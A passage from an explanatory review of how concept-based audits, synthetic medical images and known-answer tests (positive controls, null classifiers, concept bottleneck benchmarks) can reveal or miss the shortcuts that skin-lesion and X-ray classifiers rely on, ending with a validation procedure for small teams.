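| Blue-whitish veil | Some, especially SIIM-ISIC | Malignant |
| Net-like texture of the background skin | Scanoma, ModelDerm | Benign |
| Brown spots on the background skin | Several | Differs between classifiers |
| Hair on the background skin | Several | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs |
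| Pinker background | Most | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Darker background skin in photographs | Several, especially SIIM-ISIC | Malignant |

Dermatologists also use the first four features, and darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's opposite response on dermoscopic images is less surprising because it was trained only on ordinary photographs. The background features are more worrying. Brown spots may reflect sun damage, which is a risk factor, but the team found no literature establishing the other background features as common signs of melanoma.

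The pink background usually covered the whole image, which suggested a change in lighting or colour balance. The team tested this without a generator, by using a formula to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the dermatologists' readings. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the study's best causal evidence for a single feature, because the formula changed only the colour.

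The evidence for the other features is weaker. DeGrave argues that every difference within a pair matters to the classifier, but the training does not guarantee this, because none of its three terms would necessarily penalise a reversible change that the classifier ignored. Several features also changed at once, so the pairs do not show the causal effect of any one. The share of pairs in which a feature differed is not an effect size, because it depends on what the generator tends to change and what the readers notice. The two dermatologists generally agreed on the direction of an effect but not on how often it occurred.

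### What expert reading afterwards costs

This audit needed no concept labels in advance, and the dermatologists could report features that nobody had listed. They took about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs. At that rate, reading 192 pairs for each of five classifiers would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, or roughly five hours per classifier, not counting the initial screening.

Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. It also required the classifier's weights, which several developers refused to share. By contrast, an auditor who adds a drain to an X-ray needs only the classifier's outputs.

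Experts' readings of the generated images apply only to the classifier used to generate them. Auditors can reuse SkinCon's labels for any future skin model, but a sixth classifier would need new generators and another round of expert reading. Having experts read generated images therefore suits an audit of one important model whose shortcuts are unknown. A hospital that wants to check ten products for a known problem with ink could do so far more cheaply using a set of photographs with and without ink.

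### Features that edits can miss

Edits confined to a mask miss features that span the whole image, such as contrast or colour balance. Software can change some of these by formula, as in the colour test, but a formula may not match the real cause. When DeGrave's team changed brightness in three ways, the conclusions varied considerably with the method. The team therefore couldn't tell whether the effect of darker background skin came from skin tone or lighting.

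Large changes are also difficult. DeGrave warns that generators of this type may seldom change the size of a lesion. The fact that size was not among the differences the dermatologists noted most often is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores it. The same applies to replacing the whole background and to rare objects such as stitches. Readers may also overlook a real difference because they have no name for it.

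Some concepts cannot be edited on their own. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can be changed while the others stay fixed, but they note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. Similarly, an edit to the hospital of origin would have to change several things at once, so it could not show which of them changed the score. Training models on data with different links between hospital and disease, as Zech and colleagues did, is a better test of whether such a cue can become a shortcut.

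## How far can synthetic medical images be trusted?

Synthetic images can help train a model, but a realistic image can still be unsuitable for an audit, which depends on the difference between images with a concept and images without it. Generated X-rays that look real may lack the intended chest drain, show it in an impossible position, or always show it with ECG wires. Radiologists who reviewed CARPA's edited X-rays, for example, often thought an image was real even when it did not fully match the listed findings.

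### Anatomical errors

Image generators sometimes produce body parts in shapes that no patient has. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) looks for such errors in two sets of synthetic mammograms. The software traces the outline of the breast and measures how sharply it bends. The nipple should appear as one sharp bend, for example, so several sharp bends suggest an error. An anomaly detector trained on real mammograms then ranks the synthetic ones by how unusual their outlines are.

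Three imaging scientists checked some of the images. On average, they saw shape errors in 66% of the most unusual images from one set and 68% from the other. These rates were only 1.5 to 2 times those for the least unusual images, so the scientists also saw shape errors in many images that the software ranked as normal. Software that follows the breast's outline can't detect errors inside it.

Both sets also contained too many large breasts, including some larger than any in the real data. If an auditor compared synthetic images of a concept with real images without it, the CAV could partly represent breast size.

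### Missing small objects

Synthetic images can omit small objects and rare findings even when the overall anatomy looks right. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) compared generated X-rays with the most similar training images and found that small blood vessels and foreign objects were often missing from the generated versions.

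In one experiment, the researchers also trained the generator on flipped and slightly rotated X-rays. In the examples they show, four generated images lack a wire-like structure visible in the original, and in seven the letter "L" in the corner is blurred. Flipping may explain the blurred letter, because it puts a mirror-image "L" in the opposite corner. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur.

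An auditor would want to test whether a model relies on cues such as wires and left/right markers. If a generator omits these cues, its images would make the model look less dependent on shortcuts than it is.

### Copies of training patients

A generator can also reproduce scans from its training data, a problem researchers call memorisation. This threatens patients' privacy. It can also make a concept set look larger than it is, because 500 images copied from 20 real X-rays add little to the original 20.

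Dar and colleagues trained generators on knee and brain MRI scans, CT scans of heart arteries, and X-rays. Averaged over these experiments, their detection method classed 68.7% of the synthetic images as copies and 37.2% of the training images as memorised. Copies included versions that were flipped, rotated or slightly different in detail. Two experts each reviewed 50 suspected X-ray copies, and each rejected six.

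Training on flipped and rotated X-rays cut the share of memorised images from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the same as the method's false alarm rate of 5.9% on X-rays the generator had never seen. But wires and markers also disappeared in this experiment, so a remedy for copying can make the images less suitable for an audit.

Image generators vary widely in how much they copy their training scans. In *RELICT-NI* (Aydin, Koch and colleagues, 2025), raters judged 45 of 50 synthetic head CT scans to be copies, but only 5 of 50 synthetic MRI scans of brain arteries. The CT generator was trained on 774 scans of 387 patients and the MRI generator on 1,782 scans. The two generators also had different designs, so the number of scans may not explain the difference. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) lists other risk factors, including duplicate training images, long training and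 text prompts unique to each image.

Some generators show no sign of copying. *CRAFT* (2026) found no near-duplicates, even with a training set of only 454 images. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* found none among 880 generated scans, but it also showed that a test for copying can mislead. One measure flagged 91% of the generated scans as possible copies when it compared them with 4,080 training scans and 880 test scans. With 880 training scans and 880 test scans, it flagged 63.5%, and it also flagged 38.5% of real test scans. An auditor therefore also needs to run any copy detector on real, unseen images.

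### Links between findings and patient groups

Image generators can reproduce an unbalanced mix of patients from their training data. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* describes a study by Lucie Joerg and colleagues, who generated 4,000 images of 20 skin conditions in mid-2024. Only 10.2% showed dark skin. Two dermatology residents assessed 200 of the images and judged that 15% accurately showed the intended condition.

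| Generator | Images showing dark skin | Images rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | 0.94% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | 22% |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | 22.5% |

Firefly's images showed dark skin about as often as it occurs in the US population, but they almost never showed the right condition. A representative mix of patients is therefore not evidence that the images are medically accurate. The generators tested were general-purpose models from 2024, so newer models or those trained on dermatology images may do better. *Exploring the Potential of DALL-E 2 in Pediatric Dermatology*, which tested an older generator, found that acne was the only condition for which the images were mostly accurate.

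For an audit, the correlation between a group and a finding matters more than the group's overall share of the images. If 95% of the generated images with redness showed light skin, compared with 70% of those without, the CAV for redness would partly represent light skin. A generator trained on SkinCon's labels could learn such a correlation because the annotators probably missed some redness on dark skin.

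There is less direct evidence on these links. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025) used a design suited to studying them, generating faces of patients with 14 diseases, many of which mainly affect one sex or age group. Links between two findings are easier to measure. For example, the pigmentation edits described earlier also added blue-whitish veil.

### Coarse images and shifted colours

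Some generators produce images too coarse to show the concept. If a chest X-ray covered 35 centimetres with 28 pixels, a size common in small test datasets, each pixel would span more than a centimetre and the thin line at the lung's edge would be invisible. Higher-resolution images can also fail to show the concept if the generator blurs details. The better of the two knee MRI generators that Dar and colleagues tested preserved most of the overall anatomy but not small structures.

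Synthetic images can also differ from real ones in colour. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, found a colour bias in synthetic microscope images of tissue. For individual features, about 1% to 5% of the synthetic images fell outside the range of the real ones, most notably for brightness and colour. Such a shift can affect an audit even if people barely notice it. For example, DeepDerm responds to pinker images, so a generator that added a pink tint along with a concept could make the concept seem to affect DeepDerm's output when it didn't.

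### What FID measures

Researchers most often judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes real and synthetic images through Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs, and compares the resulting activations. For each set, it calculates the average activation *μ* and the covariance Σ, which describes how the activation's numbers vary together:

FID = |*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₛ|² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

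Here *r* stands for real, *s* for synthetic, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better, and 0 means the two sets have the same average and covariance.

With only one number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose that number is 1 for images with a drain and 0 for the rest, and 2% of the real images show a drain. A generator that never draws drains would have an FID of 0.02² + 0.14² = 0.02. Suppose a second number measures brightness. A generator that draws drains correctly but raises the brightness of every image by 0.2 would have an FID of 0.04, which is a worse score than that of the generator that never draws drains.

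In practice, FID combines 2,048 numbers, and none of them has to represent drains. The two mammogram sets with shape errors had FIDs of 22 and 43, within the 10 to 50 range that Deshpande and colleagues describe as usual for synthetic medical images. *M3-Score* (2026) cites evidence that most standard measures barely respond to local changes such as distorted tumour boundaries. *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (2022) also found that a low FID did not guarantee correct medical image statistics.

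FID can get worse as the images become more useful. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026), one generator of handwritten digits kept producing the same few variants. Adding noise during its training worsened its FID from 50 to 92 but raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on its images from 0.40 to about 0.50. The noise seems to have made the digits more varied.

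Choosing training images by FID is still better than choosing them at random. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, generated 275,472 skin images and used each of 16 quality measures to select 8,012 of them. They trained classifiers on each selection and scored the classifiers from 0 to 1, giving more weight to sensitivity than to false alarms. The average score was 0.511 with images chosen by FID and 0.475 with a random selection.

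For dermatofibroma, a benign growth and the rarest class, using FID gave no measurable advantage. The generator setting with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs. This closeness alone does not prove copying, because real photographs not used in training were about equally close.

FID works best as an initial screen. According to the *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (2024), the organisers first used an FID limit of 30 to exclude obviously unrealistic entries and a separate test to detect copying. They then analysed the images' statistics.

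### The ScoreCard toolkit

Kahaki and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed ScoreCard to report several aspects of quality separately. It follows a scheme called the 7Cs.

| Dimension | What it covers | How ScoreCard assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Similarity between real and synthetic features | Cosine similarity and distances between distributions |
| Coverage | How much of the real variety is present | Spread of the features and overlap with real images |
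| Constraint | Anatomical and other known limits | Constraint violation rate |
| Completeness | Information that should accompany the images | Share of missing entries |
| Consistency | Whether completeness is similar across patient groups or over time | Differences between groups |
| Comprehension | Clarity of the documentation | Checklist |
| Compliance | Laws and institutional policies | Not measured |

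The constraint violation rate (CVR) is the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule:

CVR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₖ *I*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ₖ)

*N* is the number of images, and *I*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ₖ) is 1 if image *s*ᵢ breaks rule *c*ₖ and 0 if it does not. Suppose an auditor checks five synthetic chest X-rays against three rules: both lungs are present, no ribs merge, and any drain passes through the chest wall. One image lacks a lung, another breaks the other two rules, and the remaining three break none. The maximum of *I* across the three rules is 1 for two of the five images, so the CVR is 2/5, or 40%, even though there are three violations.

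A low CVR is informative only about the errors the rules cover. An X-ray that should show a drain but does not would pass all three rules. ScoreCard can also set its limits from the range of values in real images, so a correct image of a rare finding may fail because the real set contains nothing like it.

In a pathology study, researchers generated 160 synthetic images from 16 real tissue images. The synthetic features generally matched the real ones well, but 44% of the accompanying data entries were missing, compared with 12% for the real images. Missing patient details could prevent an auditor from checking subgroups.

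**Mammography.** The researchers compared the two sets from the breast outline study with mammograms from US patients. The set from a generator trained on Swedish images had a cosine similarity of 0.902 and an overlap of 0.758, while the set based on Vietnamese images had 0.784 and 0.410. The generators also differed in design, so the difference in country may not explain the gap. Both sets contained shape errors, so even a similarity of 0.902 does not rule out such errors.

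The synthetic head CT images came from a simulated CT scanner and digital models of the head, not from a generator trained on patient scans. Images simulating contrast dye had a similarity of 0.032 to real scans, and those without dye scored close to zero. The comparison used only average brightness, and all the real scans involved dye, so the poor match for images without dye is unsurprising. Still, the simulated scans varied far less than the real ones, which shows that carefully modelled anatomy does not guarantee realistic variety.

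Kahaki and colleagues set no pass marks and are still studying how the scores relate to model performance. They also state that their conclusions do not necessarily represent the FDA's official position, so a good ScoreCard report is not regulatory approval.

### Scarce data limits the generator too

Generated images are most attractive when real ones are scarce, but a generator then has few examples to learn from. Arroyo Galende and colleagues tested this with ten images per class from three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), OCTMNIST (retinal scans in four classes) and OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT images in 11 classes). They trained classifiers only on generated images and tested them on real ones.

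For the abdominal images, two of the three kinds of generator led to an accuracy of about 0.6, far above the 0.09 expected from guessing. For the retinal scans, all three led to accuracy close to guessing. One had an FID of about 50 on those scans, half that of the other two, but its images were no more useful. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the study did not test large generators pretrained on millions of other images, so its results may understate how useful those would be.

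Scarcity of real images also makes synthetic ones harder to check. Kumarasinghe and colleagues note that calculating FID properly for a single class takes roughly 2,048 real images. In their data, only ordinary moles had that many training images. The other six classes had between 92 and 890, so they could not use FID to judge synthetic images of the classes that most needed them.

The problem is less severe for new combinations of features that are common in the training data. A generator trained on many images of chest drains and many of healthy lungs might be able to produce an image of a drain in a patient without a pneumothorax, even if few training images show that combination. A rare skin disease on dark skin is harder to generate because the training data may contain few examples of how it looks. In both cases, the auditor needs some real examples to check the synthetic images against.

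### What each use has to prove

Training depends least on each synthetic image being correct, because the developer can measure whether the model improves on real patients. When Kumarasinghe and colleagues added 8,012 images selected by FID to their real training data, the average score on real test images rose from 0.515 to 0.570. Their own selection method raised it to about 0.585. However, they trained the classifier on real images alone just once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026), synthetic images of dark skin helped models outline lesions in real photographs. Neither result shows that each image contains the right concept, since a model can improve despite some bad examples.

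Representing a concept is more demanding, because the images must show the concept with the variety it has in real images and must not differ consistently from the comparison images in any other way. Checking this requires comparing them with real examples, as described earlier.

Synthetic images are hardest to justify for estimating clinical performance, because they must also match real cases in difficulty and in how often each kind occurs. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* (Ulrich, Zink and colleagues, 2025) tested software that estimates skin type from images. For arms, the software assigned the correct Fitzpatrick type in 66.7% of generated images but only 0.5% of images of real patients (1 of 214). For faces, it did better on real images (20.2%) than on generated ones (10.3%).

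The researchers had used generated images partly to add darker skin, so the two sets contained different mixes of skin types. This may explain some of the differences, but they changed direction between arms and faces, so no simple correction would work for both. Synthetic images could still reveal that a drain raises a model's pneumothorax score, but a hospital would need real patients to find out how many cases the model misses.

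## Do concept audits find what a model is known to use?

Concept audits can find a concept that researchers have trained a model to use, but their success depends on the method, the images and the design of the test. Some audits also give significant results for models that have learned nothing about the disease.

The evidence comes from known-answer tests, in which researchers plant a signal in the training images, or train a model to detect a single concept, and then check whether the audit identifies it. The tests of ICON used simulated pictures, and those of Visual Concept Ranking used simple shapes. A model trained to use a known concept is a positive control, and a model trained on shuffled labels is a null classifier.

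### Planted signals

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. In one version of the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

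The researchers first checked that each model used its signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not assigned to the class the signal accompanied. They then added the signal and counted how many images switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they treated the model as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal tested, they treated the model as normal.

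TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, and it raised no false alarms for the normal models. It detected the blur poorly even when they included it. When they left out the planted signal, the remaining concepts scored much the same in normal models as in models that relied on it. Saliency maps often highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants clearly rejected the faulty models only when they were warned about possible spurious signals and used TCAV, giving a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal signals the user does not know about.

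A sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of what a model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted coloured squares, backgrounds and colour casts in small pictures of clothes, then trained networks to produce saliency maps that focused on the clothes. This training raised the average share of the map that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points, but it improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the planted cues no longer matched the labels.

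### Different images, different answers

The images used for an audit can change its result even when the model stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in a scene classifier, one from each of two public photo collections. Linear classifiers detected the concepts fairly well in both collections, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, which means they were almost at right angles.

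The researchers suspect differences between the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend auditing with images that resemble the model's training data, but a hospital may not be able to do this for a product it has bought.

They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers and bathtubs, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network may have recognised bathrooms some other way. Similarly, if a network can detect pneumothorax more easily than it can detect the lung's edge, it may be using something other than the edge, such as a chest drain.

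### A generator with seven knobs

Tests with tags and stripes do not show whether an audit can recover the signs that doctors use. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026) addresses this gap. Its researchers trained a diffusion model on 584 melanomas and 8,760 benign lesions from ISIC 2020, a public collection of dermoscopy images.

The generator takes seven numbers, which the researchers call knobs, one for each structure on a checklist for assessing moles: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression areas, where part of the lesion has faded or scarred. The researchers turned one knob from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six, the starting noise and the target colour fixed. The audit result for that knob is the average change in the classifier's logit.

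ISIC 2020 has no expert labels for these concepts, so a concept bottleneck model trained on Derm7pt supplied pseudo-labels to train the generator. A second model, trained separately on the same Derm7pt images, measured which concepts appeared in the generated images.

The researchers traced the unrealistic colours of most early images to the starting noise, whose average red, green and blue values accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished images' average colour. They fitted the relationship

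*c* = *Wm* + *b*

where *m* is the average colour of the noise and *c* is that of the finished image. For each image they drew a target colour *t* from the range found in real lesions, solved *Wm* = *t* − *b* for *m*, and shifted the noise to that average. The share of images with outlying colours fell from about 80% to between 7% and 13%. The correction matters because colour affects these classifiers. Changing only the target colour moved their logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

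Four knobs were usable: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression areas. By the second model's measurements, each raised its own concept more than any other knob did. This is a weak requirement, because a knob can meet it while changing other concepts more than its own. The table shows the main side effects, in standard deviations (SD) of real images.

| Knob | Main side effects |
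|---|---|
| Pigmentation | Veil +7.2 and streaks +3.2, compared with +3.2 for pigmentation itself |
| Regression areas | Veil +2.2 |
| Blood vessels | Pigment network −1.1 |

The pigmentation knob changes more than pigmentation in the image, so a large effect shows that the classifier responds to the whole change.

### Why the first validity test failed

The researchers trained two models as positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for veil. Each learned to separate images in the top quarter of pseudo-labels for its concept from those in the bottom quarter. Before running the audit, the researchers decided to trust it only if the knob for each control's concept produced the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of four starting points, such as concept values taken from real benign lesions.

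The pigmentation control passed from all four, but the veil control failed from all four, so the audit was invalid by its own rule. The researchers found that the veil control was badly designed. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil pseudo-label of 0.5 or more, so the top and bottom quarters differed by just 0.33 SD in veil, compared with 1.22 SD in blood vessels and 1.12 SD in pigment network. The control had probably learned those larger differences instead, since its logit rose by 4.9 with the blood vessel knob and by only 1.2 with the veil knob.

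TCAV passed the faulty veil control. The researchers had used the same pseudo-labels to choose TCAV's concept images and to train the control, so both contained the same mistake. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns of a similar problem with CAVs built from correlated labels.

To fix the design, the researchers matched each image that had a high pseudo-label for the target concept with an image that had a low one, the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six concepts. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 SD in the target concept and by no more than 0.158 SD, on average, in any other concept.

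The researchers built matched controls only for the four usable knobs, so matching could not fix the veil audit. Even a perfect veil detector might have failed, because the pigmentation knob adds so much veil. The later successes therefore do not show that the audit can detect reliance on veil, streaks, or dots and globules.

### Which methods recovered the target?

The team trained four matched controls for each of the four concepts, three using a ResNet-50 and one using a vision transformer. It then trained a second set of controls on labels from the second concept model, because errors in the first pseudo-labels could have affected both the generator and the controls.

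| Method | Controls with the first labels | Controls with the second labels | Agreement between retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum software | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0.21 |
| Regression on real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12, but circular | 0.98 |

The last column shows how well the concept results agreed, on average, between networks of the same design trained from different random starts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

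The second set covers only three concepts. For regression areas, the researchers found 37 training pairs, below their minimum of 50. The four controls for each concept share the same image pairs, so the 12 successes are not independent, and the researchers count each concept, rather than each control, as one piece of evidence.

The team's version of TCAV failed on all four vision transformers but on only one of the 12 ResNet-50 controls, a pigmentation control. The overall result is therefore stronger evidence against using it on transformers than against TCAV in general. The researchers ran Captum, a widely available software library, on only three matched controls, with its default settings and on a late layer. Exactly 0 or 1 made up 95.8% of its scores.

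They did not test pattern-based CAVs, which might have done better. Pahde and colleagues found pattern-based CAVs more accurate on the skin and hand images described earlier, and also on images of computer-generated birds whose class depended on a single body part.

### Why regression passed and still disagreed

The regression method uses only real images. It predicts a classifier's logit for each image from the image's average colour and its seven concept scores from the second concept model. For every matched control, the target concept had the largest coefficient. This was almost guaranteed with the second set of labels, because those labels were defined by the same concept model's scores.

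The test was fairer with the first set, but still easy. Matching makes the target nearly independent of the other measured concepts during training, so using them would barely help a control predict the target. A melanoma classifier learns from images in which the concepts occur together, so it may depend on several. The regression then has to divide the credit between correlated concepts, which such methods tend to get wrong.

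The two methods disagreed on the six main melanoma classifiers. In the regression, blood vessels had the largest concept coefficient for all six, and regression areas had a negative coefficient. In the counterfactual audit, the pigmentation knob raised the logit by 2.77 on average, the regression-area knob by 2.17, and the blood vessel knob by only 0.29.

Side effects explain part of this. The researchers estimated that the change in blood vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but that the same knob also reduced other concepts, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. The classifiers probably do respond to blood vessels, but the audit largely hid this. The researchers could not explain the opposite results for regression areas.

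### What 18 null classifiers revealed

Researchers used null classifiers earlier to test saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes training a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then comparing its explanations with those of a normal network. If the explanations look alike, they do not reflect what the normal network learned. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, researchers had reported this test only for methods that score input features, although it could work for any kind of explanation.

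The melanoma team began with one null classifier. Its largest response to any knob was only 2.3% of the median for the melanoma classifiers, so the audit seemed to have correctly found nothing. However, the null classifier's logits hardly varied, with an SD of 0.12 on real images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the team divided each classifier's effects by its own SD, the ratio rose to 47%, above their limit of 25%.

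They then trained 17 more null classifiers, and the significance test was positive in 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting point. The test checks whether one network responds consistently across many generated images, and a network trained on meaningless labels can still respond consistently to darker images. A significant result therefore does not show that a classifier learned the concept as a sign of melanoma.

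Ranking the knobs was also unreliable. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 null classifiers, and the rule for positive controls would have accepted four of them as pigmentation detectors. A better measure was the standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / SD of the classifier's logits

All eight controls had larger margins than every null classifier for pigment network and blood vessels, and seven of the eight did for pigmentation. The margins for regression areas were close to zero, so the audit's perfect score for that concept in the first set is much less convincing than it looks.

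### What the melanoma classifiers respond to

The pigmentation result replicated most consistently. The researchers trained nine more classifiers on ISIC 2020, bringing the total to 15, and turning up the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15. The average increase was 3.12, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. Turning up the knob also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, another dermoscopy collection, by 4.01 on average. The regression-area effect did not transfer to HAM10000, where only one of the six classifiers showed a clear increase.

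The average pigmentation effect for the six main classifiers was 1.01 in standardised units, about four times the average of 0.23 for the null classifiers. That average exceeded the 95th percentile of the null classifiers' effects, as did the individual effects for five of the six main classifiers. The percentile is imprecise because there were only 18 null classifiers.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from pigmentation itself. Added veil seems to account for only 3% to 18% of the effect, but the change in overall colour contributed about as much as the change in pigmentation. The measured concepts and colours explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit change, so the classifiers may also have responded to unmeasured features.

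The study has several other limits:

- The generated images are only 128 by 128 pixels, and no dermatologist checked whether they show the intended signs.
- Both concept models learned from the same Derm7pt images and may share mistakes. On 200 images from another centre, the second model could barely tell atypical pigment networks from typical ones, with an AUC of 0.58.
- The generator had seen all the ISIC 2020 melanomas, including those used to test the classifiers. The HAM10000 audit used the same generator, so it does not check the generator independently.
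- The researchers designed the matched controls after the first rule had failed, and chose the standardised margins after seeing results. They saved later rules in code before each run, but did not register them externally.

The controls are also easier to audit than a real product because each one learned to detect a single concept, whereas a melanoma classifier may rely slightly on many. An audit that passes on the controls may still miss weak reliance. ICON's test with microscope artefacts was more informative about weak reliance because it varied how strongly the artefact was linked to melanoma.

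### Synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models

Researchers have also built known-answer tests for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then use them to predict the diagnosis. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule. An ordinary network identified the type with 88% accuracy. With the right concepts, a bottleneck model reached 84.5% without help and 92.0% after perfect corrections to its uncertain cases.

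The researchers then replaced the general concept of foot shape with six specific foot types that appeared in the training images, while four other types appeared only in the test images. Accuracy after correction was 85.7%, lower than the ordinary network's, because nobody can correct a concept that is missing from the list. A more flexible design still encoded the missing foot shape, which a probe could read with 99% accuracy, but made little use of it.

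Automatic labels caused a worse problem. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, perfect corrections to the standard model's concept predictions reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Replacing the model's raw concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers had a similar effect, so it must have relied on extra information in the raw scores, a problem called leakage.

The pattern also appeared on Derm7pt. Correcting every concept in the uncertain cases raised the accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. Correcting up to two concepts lowered the accuracy of a model trained on CLIP's labels from 69.7% to 60.0%. A bottleneck model built with automatic labels therefore needs its own audit, even though its concepts have names.

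Labellers with similar average accuracy can also differ in how much their corrections help. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the robot questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%. The language model's corrections helped less because its answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were guesses.

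Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse. For example, if two mistakes cancel out, fixing only one lets the other affect the prediction. They found more harm when the concept list was less complete, and reduced it by penalising harmful corrections during training.

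Two other benchmarks test different weaknesses. *SUB* (2025) uses generated birds with one attribute swapped for another. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time, but the best bottleneck model did so 45.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the models had learned which attributes usually occur together. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses 16 abstract patterns. Four of them appear in the images but are unrelated to the class, so a correct explanation should leave them out.

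Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks for diagnosing problems, not ranking models, and warn that accuracy on such simplified tasks may overestimate performance on real data.

### A validation procedure for a small team

A small team can test its audit before using the results. The melanoma team ran its audits on two modest graphics processors from an online service, and its second set of controls needed only 109 to 190 training pairs per concept. The steps below use chest drains as an example.

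1. **Write down the rules first.** The team lists the concepts, the layers, the minimum number of image pairs and the result that counts as a pass. It saves a dated copy before running anything.

2. **Build matched positive controls.** It pairs X-rays with and without a drain that have the same diagnosis and similar values for other concepts, such as ECG wires. It then trains at least three networks, preferably of the same design as the audited model, to detect the drain. Existing drain labels for ChestX-ray14 could work here even though they cover only pneumothorax cases, because both images in a pair need the same diagnosis anyway. The team would still have to label wires and other devices.

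3. **Check what the controls learned.** Someone other than the original labeller checks the balance of a sample of pairs. The team also pastes drains into some images and erases them from others, since a network trained to detect drains may have learned to detect the dressings around them.

4. **Add a weaker control.** The team trains a pneumothorax model on images in which drains are only moderately linked to the diagnosis, then edits drains in test images to measure how much it relies on them. This shows whether the audit can find a shortcut that is only part of what a model uses.

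5. **Train null classifiers.** The team shuffles the diagnosis labels differently for each one. With *R* null classifiers, the smallest tail probability it can report is 1/(*R* + 1), so it needs at least 19 to reach 0.05. A team that can afford only five can still spot an audit that gives strong results for everything.

6. **Run the same audit on every model.** For methods that measure changes in the logit, the team divides each effect by the SD of that model's logits and compares the margins of the controls with those of the null classifiers. TCAV scores need no such scaling. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends testing TCAV with several concept sets and layers, examples from other hospitals or scanners, and concepts that should have no effect.

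7. **Report each concept separately.** If the audit finds drains in the controls but misses ECG wires, the team can report its result for drains and should call the result for wires untested. If a concept has too few pairs to build a control, it should say that too.

A hospital that buys a model may not know its design or have access to its activations. It can still use these controls to test an audit based on edited images and model outputs, but it cannot check whether TCAV would work on the purchased model itself.

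## How large are skin-tone gaps, and can concept audits find them?

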